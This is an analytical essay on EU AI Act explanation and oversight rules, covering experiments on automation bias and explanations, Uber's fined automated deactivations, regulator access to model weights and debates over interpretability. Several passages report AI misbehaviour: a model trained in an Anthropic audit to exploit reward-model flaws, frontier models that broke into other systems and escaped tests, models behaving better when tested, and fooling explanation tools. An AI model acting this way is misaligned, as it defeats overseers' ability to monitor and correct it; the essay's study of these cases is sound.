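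Paired testing can also miss disability discrimination, however well the test is designed. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, so a model that gave two identical CVs the same score could still be part of an unlawful process, for example if it marked both down for a long gap for medical treatment.

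## Do explanations help a human overseer catch wrong decisions?

A recruiter who read the CV with the long gap might realize that the candidate had been in the hospital and overrule the model's low score. European law relies on people like her to catch mistakes that testing has missed. To do that, they have to recognize wrong outputs, and in experiments, explanations have helped people do this much less than one would expect.

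### What the law asks of the overseer

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the AI Act's text as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
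- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- bring the system to a safe stop

Because the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example, it doesn't clearly oblige the bank's supplier to attach attribution scores to every decision. The European Commission's *Article 13* page doesn't clearly require them either. The system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and the instructions must state how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate. But the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain an output only "where applicable", so a supplier whose model can't explain single decisions may have nothing to describe.

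The bank then chooses the overseer, who under the European Commission's *Article 26* must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article leaves the bank free to organize its own resources and doesn't set how much time the overseer should have for each file. For lending and hiring, these duties now start in December 2027.

The GDPR also gives the bank a reason to have a reviewer, even one who never catches a mistake, because a meaningful review takes the decision outside Article 22.

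The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to define meaningful human intervention. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on both the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act, and the authority published the final guidance that July. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains that a review must be more than symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the review's outcome. The reviewer must also consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An officer who sees only the 0.14 and a chart of the 20 facts behind it would probably fall short, because he has nothing to compare the model's output with.

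### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

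The Dutch authority found that nobody at Uber had reviewed these deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also held that a review has to be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. A clerk who could only confirm each deactivation would therefore not have met the requirement.

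The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, which breached Article 13 of the GDPR. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) takes this to mean that drivers are owed information about the logic involved and the consequences, not only a notice of deactivation.

Uber disputes much of this. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of several years and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show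 how many drivers lost income.

The chance to dispute a suspension is a better argument, but it comes late for someone who lives on weekly earnings. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. A later review also helps only people who ask for one, and PPC Land cites a survey by the authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

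Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. The appeal was still open in November 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The law firm adds that Uber's process might have been illegal even under Britain's looser rules, because they still require safeguards.

Suppose a company in Uber's position has a person review every suspension before it takes effect. The software flags a driver for taking unnecessary detours, and an attribution tool reports that extra distance contributed most to the flag. That explanation would be equally accurate for a driver who cheated his passengers and one who drove around a closed bridge. The reviewer can see from it why the software flagged the trip, but not whether the bridge was closed, which he needs to know to judge the suspension.

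### Clinicians and a biased model

A well-known test of whether explanations help people catch a faulty model comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians reviewed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

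In some cases a reasonably accurate model gave its own estimates. In others the researchers had biased the model on purpose, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. They also randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see explanations, in the form of heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With one, their accuracy was:

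| Model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

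The heat maps for the biased model could mark regions that had no medical bearing on the diagnosis, so they weren't misleading in the way the bank's letter about income was. Those marks should have warned the clinicians that something was wrong. But to use the warning, a clinician had to ask why a model for detecting pneumonia relied on that part of the image, and about two-thirds of them hadn't known that models could be biased in this way. An overseer therefore needs both a faithful explanation and an understanding of what a sound one would look like.

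The study used online cases, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patients or order another test. In a hospital they might have caught more errors, although they would also have been busier.

### Recruiters and loan officers

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment much closer to the decisions that the AI Act covers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some got recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

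The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance about when to override a recommendation.

The experiment varied the recommendations, not the explanations, so it doesn't show how an explanation would have changed the result. An ordinary explanation probably wouldn't have helped much, though, because a loan officer reviewing one woman's refusal has no otherwise identical man's file to compare it with. The participants' wish for guidance also matters, because the authority to override a recommendation is of little use to employees who don't know when the bank wants them to use it.

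### How an explanation can raise accuracy and hide errors

Suppose a bank's model makes 100 recommendations, and 10 of them are wrong. A loan officer reviews all 100, first without explanations and then, with a similar batch, with them (the numbers are invented):

| | Right recommendations he accepts (of 90) | Wrong recommendations he catches (of 10) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85 | 4 | 89 |
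| With explanations | 89 | 2 | 91 |

An experiment that measured only the last column would show that explanations help. They help by persuading the officer to accept the model's decision more often, including when it is wrong. The bank may be happy with that, but the law put the officer there to protect people the model wrongly refuses, and he now corrects half as many of those refusals.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Many explanations look much the same for right and wrong outputs. For example, a chart explaining a loan decision lists income, existing debts and recent inquiries whether the decision is right or wrong, and all of these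 are sensible things for a lender to consider.

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which was short and gave a weight for each factor, while others saw only the price it predicted. People who saw a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do, but seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model had priced an unusual apartment badly. The researchers suspected information overload, since participants who were reading the weights paid less attention to the apartment.

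Time pressure makes this worse. A loan officer who handles 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If his screen shows attribution scores for 20 facts and he spends 30 seconds checking each fact against the documents, the checking alone takes ten minutes. He will probably read the top two or three facts and accept them if they sound reasonable.

Reviews of the research don't suggest that these are isolated failures. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how explanations affect users' understanding, trust and mental effort, then their reliance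 on the system, and then results such as catching errors. It concludes that researchers still lack a clear account of how these steps connect. An experiment can show that an explanation increases trust without showing that it improves decisions, and the evidence needed for the AI Act is about decisions.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations in fluent prose, which people find easier to read than a chart and may find more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the responses were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a source outside the model, and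 even a layperson can tell from a contradiction that part of the text must be false.

Training alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

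The trial was small and took place in one country, and the doctors had no patient to examine. Still, it casts doubt on the part of Article 14 that asks overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, since these doctors had good reason to be aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the same provision on legal grounds. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, although the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. For example, the bank sets the officer's daily quota, and the software supplier's warnings can't change it.

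### When explanations did help

Explanations work better when checking them is quicker than doing the task oneself. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies and 731 participants. People had to find the right exit from a maze, and an AI suggested one. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference, because people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, an explanation that marked the suggested route helped people reject wrong answers, because they could see whether the line ran through a wall.

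Few legal decisions are easy to check as a whole, but some parts of them are. If a language model writes that an applicant missed a payment in March and links the statement to the line in her bank records, a loan officer can check it in seconds. He can't look up whether that missed payment should outweigh ten years of regular ones. An explanation that points to facts in the documents can therefore help him much more than one that gives reasons for the judgment.

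When people see the AI's advice also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People liked them less, though, and the designs they disliked most tended to work best. A bank that lets loan officers pick the screen they prefer may well end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

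The AI Act requires something like an independent judgment in one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement and border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### Aids beyond an explanation of each case

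Interpretability research can also give the overseer tools that don't argue for the model's answer. One is a warning that a case is unlike those the model learned from. The program records the model's activations on its training cases, computes their average *μ* and how they vary together (the covariance *Σ*), and measures how far the activation *h* for a new case lies from that average:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

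It warns the officer if *D* is larger than it was for, say, 99% of the training cases. A self-employed diver with income in three currencies might trigger the warning, and the officer would know to judge her file himself. If he receives 1,000 ordinary applications a month, about ten of those would trigger it too.

One of the apartment experiments tested a simple version of this by telling participants that an apartment had an odd combination of rooms. They then relied less on the model's price, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula largely disappeared. But such a warning covers only unusual cases. The biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues went wrong on patients over 80, whom hospitals see every day, so no warning would have appeared.

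A probe, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, could catch faults of that kind by alerting the officer whenever the lending model's activations represented the applicant's nationality. As the Bank of England mortgage experiment showed, a model can represent race without using it, so an alert would be a reason to investigate rather than proof that nationality affected the decision. There would also be many false alarms. Suppose nationality affects 20 of 1,000 decisions, and the officer is alerted to 16 of them and to 49 (5%) of the other 980. He would investigate 65 decisions to find 16 real cases, and after a few weeks he might stop checking the alerts.

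No published trial seems to have tested whether such flags help overseers of decisions about people, such as loan officers, make fewer mistakes.

The overseer could also test a factor on request, as the bank's engineer did with the postcode. This gives him a verifiable fact about the model and, unlike a ready-made explanation, lets him choose the question. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied this approach in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-Distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or guessed people's professions from short biographies, and some could change the inputs and see how the AI's prediction changed. Those who could do this found the AI more useful but were hardly more accurate, and the researchers suspected that the tool could reinforce people's existing biases.

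One explanation is that people test what they already suspect. An officer who believes that low income causes defaults will raise the income, see the risk fall and feel confirmed, without trying the postcode. The bank could avoid this by having the program test a fixed list of changes on every refusal and show only those that reverse it. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built *TalkToModel*, a system that answers questions about a model in conversation, including what would happen if a factor changed. In their test, 73% of healthcare workers said they would rather use it than a conventional point-and-click tool. That is encouraging, but the apartment and ingredient experiments both show why preferring a tool is weak evidence of how many errors people will catch with it.

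### Does oversight only shift the blame?

The researcher Ben Green questions human oversight more broadly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies don't protect anyone. He argues that they also do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and its supplier blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

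Suppose a journalist finds that the bank's model refuses people because of their postcode. The bank can answer that a trained officer reviewed every refusal, although he had eight minutes for each and saw only a score and a chart that listed income first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for the system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

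The AI Act addresses part of this objection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14, which says oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and risk management. A supplier therefore can't rely on the overseer to make up for a model that should never have been sold. Companies also remain legally responsible, as Uber did when the Dutch authority fined it. But the Act doesn't stop a company from disciplining an employee for failing at an impossible task.

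A better reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software estimated the risk to a child. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores shown to call workers were wrong. The workers followed the software's recommendation less often in those cases, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had also spoken to the caller, so they had information that the software lacked, while participants in most of the experiments above had only what was on the screen.

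This suggests that oversight can work in some jobs, but Green's demand still applies. Before agencies use an algorithm, he wants them to show evidence that people can oversee it and to submit that evidence to public review. I think he is right to put the burden of proof on agencies, because no one could have predicted the hotline result from the policy that put the workers there.

Airport software already tests screeners by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners notice them. A bank could similarly add 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations to an officer's queue over a few months, and count how many he corrects with and without explanations. It would have to remove those files before any letter went to a customer.

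*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares this kind of experiment with checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments are expensive, and their results depend on the setting, so a finding about mortgage officers may not hold for recruiters. It is also unclear when a company would have to repeat them. If the bank's supplier updates the model every month, an officer who caught 60 of the 100 planted errors in January might miss most of the new model's mistakes in June.

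## Who can inspect a model closely enough to check an explanation?

A bank that rents a closed language model sends an applicant's letter to the developer's computers through an API, an interface between programs, and gets text back. If the bank refuses her, it still owes her an explanation. Suppose she asks whether her foreign name made the model call her earnings "irregular". The bank can change the name and run the letter again, but it may not notice if the developer has updated the model in the meantime. It also can't read the model's activations or suppress an internal feature for nationality, because the weights are on the developer's computers. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, while the powerful models whose safety motivates much of the research are often proprietary.

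The bank may learn little even from the rerun. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a particular result. If the model rejected the applicant in March and she complains in September, the bank may be testing a different model from the one that processed her letter.

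### What the developer must hand over

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* deals with the documents that developers of such models owe to the companies that build on them. These documents should help those companies integrate the model and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which leave out most of what the bank would need to check a reason:

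| What the bank would like to have | Does Annex XII include it? |
|---|---|
| The tasks the model is meant for, its release date, input formats and size limits | Yes |
| The architecture and number of parameters | Yes |
| The type and origin of the training data | Yes, in general terms |
| Continued access to the version that read the applicant's letter | No |
| The weights, or the activations for her letter | No |
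| The full chain of thought | No |
| Tests of whether the model's stated reasons are faithful | No |

If the bank builds its lending system itself, it gets these documents directly. If it buys the system from a software company, that company gets them, and the bank has to rely on the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

Article 25 is more promising for the bank. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, "technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply. The software company could use this to ask the developer to suppress the nationality features on a disputed letter and report whether "irregular" disappears, without receiving the weights. But the article doesn't state that the necessary assistance includes such an experiment, and a small company has little power to insist on it. The duties it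 supports also don't apply to lending and hiring until December 2027.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model itself to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents the office has requested are insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can fine a developer that refuses access.

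Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Researchers need this last kind of access to repeat experiments such as the one that suppressed the concept of preeclampsia and changed a diagnosis. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

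The regulation also lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the inspection. A developer that can't see the inspectors' queries would find it harder to divert those queries to a harmless model, which is how Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their contracts with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically exclude anyone. That may be necessary, because the companies that make the largest models, and researchers who have worked with those companies, have much of the experience with the models' internals.

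Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access mentions interpretability. They give inspectors the means to use its methods but leave the choice of methods to them. They also don't give the refused applicant any right to an inspection, and one lending decision would hardly count as a systemic risk. She would have to persuade the national authority that supervises high-risk systems to investigate the bank. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, if that authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it may ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. Her complaint could therefore lead to an examination of the model's internals, but only if both authorities acted.

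### What the Code of Practice says about looking inside

The most capable models have further duties, and developers can use a voluntary code to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code never uses the word "interpretability". Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Several passages bear on the subject:

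- "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" is on a list of possible sources of systemic risk that developers must consider.
- Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought.
- The report that a developer sends to the AI Office must cover changes that affect its safeguards, and the chapter's examples include a chain of thought that people find harder to read.
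- A sound evaluation may use techniques that increase transparency, such as reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings".

Independent outside evaluators get the same access as the internal teams, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

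The access an evaluator gets depends largely on how people read "as appropriate". A developer can argue that testing whether its model helps people make weapons requires only asking it questions and reading the answers. An evaluator who suspects that the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them has a strong case for seeing its activations, because the transcript might show nothing wrong. The developer has to tell the AI Office what access it gave, so the office can at least see when an evaluator worked without activations.

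### What the Commission has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

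OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, but that lawyers dispute this.

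One of the Commission's questions comes close to interpretability. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, which can end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so there is no public sign yet that the Commission has used its power to examine weights or activations. However, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself.

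### An audit with a planted fault

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much such access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a bad aim and asked other researchers to find it.

Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed flaw was that graders preferred recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever the graders would reward.

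Four teams, who knew nothing about this training, had up to three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions through an API and did not find the aim.

A bank that rents a model is in the same position as the fourth team, which had only API access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous evaluations should include methods that look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does, and the result fits that argument. But we can't tell from the exercise how much the weights alone contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws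 the model exploited. A lender's model that had learned to penalize applicants with foreign names would probably have learned it from thousands of ordinary texts, none of which states the rule. Only one team was restricted to the API, so its failure could also be partly bad luck.

Developers now use similar methods on models they intend to release, and report some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes early versions that sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one user wrote in English about drinking vodka while his mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. The researchers used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, and found signs that Opus 4.6 had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. They linked the behavior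 to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the answer.

The model inferred the user's native language, which the message did not state. A lending model could make the same inference from a letter and keep writing in English, so the bank would never notice. The developer could find the inference, as Anthropic did here, but only if it looked, and it decides which investigations to run and which to publish.

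### Can an outsider trust the result?

Suppose the developer investigates the applicant's case and tells the bank that nationality played no part. The bank, or a judge, would want to know that the developer examined the same model that read her letter. Copies of a model are easy to compare because a program can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does. If the copy sent to the AI Office has the same fingerprint as the model running on the developer's servers, the weights are identical.

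But the developer owns the servers. An inspector with access to them can take the model's fingerprint on the day of the visit, but that can't show whether the same model ran in March unless somebody recorded its fingerprint then. Comparing answers is less reliable because the public service may add hidden instructions, filter the output or send easy questions to a smaller model. Even the same weights can give slightly different answers on different machines.

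The outsider also needs evidence that the tool works. Planting a known fault, as Marks and colleagues did, is a good test, but finding one fault doesn't show that the tool would find another. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability still lacks agreed standards for success, and that many studies don't rigorously compare their methods with the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues found that different accounts of the same small network can pass every test.

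It is harder still to show that the developer has left nothing out. Suppose a model treats one letter in 10,000 unfairly because of a rare combination of name and profession. If an inspector tests *n* randomly chosen letters, the chance of meeting at least one such case is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 1/10,000 and 3,000 letters, the chance that an unfair case turns up is about 26%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 letters, and the inspector must also recognize the case. Looking inside the model could shorten the search, because a feature that links the name to default might be visible without the exact letter that triggers it, but failing to find such a feature would still prove little.

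This verification problem is largely unsolved, and the law currently relies on what developers report. Uuk summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them, for example by verifying evaluation results. Staffing may limit such checks. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

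### Amodei and his critics

Whether more access would help depends partly on how good the tools become. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the ideal tool to a brain scan, which doctors use to find an illness without first knowing what it is. He also noted that opaque models can't be used where the law requires explanations, such as in mortgage decisions.

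Amodei wanted more researchers to work on interpretability. He proposed light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wanted export controls on advanced chips to slow China's progress, which he thought would give interpretability more time to catch up.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to this kind of optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that more than a decade of work had produced little of practical use. In their view, large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and shouldn't be expected to reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also noted that Google DeepMind had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. They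 preferred to study how a model represents a concept such as honesty across many units at once, without first working out what each small part does.

Their argument is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against Amodei's goal of detecting faults, because a doctor can detect a tumor without understanding the whole brain. The law seldom requires a complete explanation either. An applicant who wants to know whether her name affected the decision needs only a reliable test for that one fault.

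Amodei's deadline hasn't passed, but current methods still fall well short of his goal. Researchers can now turn activations into words, which they could hardly do when he wrote, and his company, Anthropic, uses such tools before releasing models. However, attribution graphs failed on most prompts in Anthropic's tests, and Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

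His disclosure proposal has fared better. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and the EU's code requires detailed reports to the AI Office. But the code's safety chapter doesn't require developers to use interpretability in their tests.

The critics have also gained some support. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, toward more modest, practical goals. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial gaps in models' hiring decisions with an edit close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it works on an overall direction for race and ignores the models' individual parts. But that edit also needed access to the models' activations, so a bank that has only an API can use neither kind of method, whichever side is right.

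### The missing standards

Neither the Act nor the code specifies how accurate an explanation must be or how to test it. For high-risk systems, European standards are supposed to supply these details. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers.

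The standards were due in 2025, and the delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management. Another, still in preparation, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so it is the most relevant to explanations. To be useful to the refused applicant, it would have to settle points such as how long a company must be able to rerun the model version that decided her case, how many reruns it needs before it may name a cause, and what error rate is acceptable in an explanation tool.

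International standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in 2025, describes what different people may want from an explanation and which methods are available, but sets no minimum requirements for an adequate explanation. Companies can also get certified for how they manage AI under an older standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors look at policies, responsibilities and records, so a bank could be certified without being able to find out why its rented model wrote "irregular".

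## Should the law ask for something other than an explanation?

Nobody has set a standard for how accurate an explanation must be, and few outsiders can check whether one is accurate. Some scholars conclude that the law should require something other than an explanation, but they disagree about what. The refused €10,000 loan is useful for comparing their proposals because its facts are clear. The bank wrote that it had refused the woman because of her income, but it would have approved the loan if she had had a postcode across town.

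### Does a model have reasons?

Engelfriet (2025) argues in *An Uninterpretable Right* that the right to an explanation is reassuring but misleading. Legal explanations assume that people can follow what caused a decision and that some norm justified it. According to Engelfriet, most modern machine learning systems can offer neither a cause that people can follow nor a norm. A judge who rules against a tenant can point to the unpaid rent and the clause that required payment, but the bank can only say that about 14 in 100 people with files like the woman's would fail to repay. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she lived across town doesn't explain why an address should matter.

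*Lost in Translation* (2024) calls explanation tools risky because people and models decide so differently, and urges regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation. The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or aimed at the wrong target, according to MINT Research's summary of their work, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports that other critics see a double standard, because the right demands more transparency than service companies and public bodies normally provide.

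These critics underrate how useful plain facts can be. The postcode isn't a legal reason, but discrimination law supplies the legal rule, so her lawyer needs only the fact from the explanation. *An Uninterpretable Right* concedes that explanations may help auditors examine a system, and a fact that helps an auditor can help her too. Legislators could also remove the double standard by extending the duty to human decisions, as the American credit law does. If they abolished the right, she would have no way to question the refusal.

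### Justifying the refusal

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, would have the bank justify its decision. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the applicant learns nothing she can use. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers saw passages that tools such as LIME and SHAP had marked as influential. The lawyers, who normally work with facts, evidence and arguments, weren't sure how to interpret them, and a borrower would probably find it at least as hard.

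Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a result and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe what went on in her mind. In Poland, an expert's opinion doesn't bind the judge, and she can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Górski expects the same from a bank that buys a credit score. He reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

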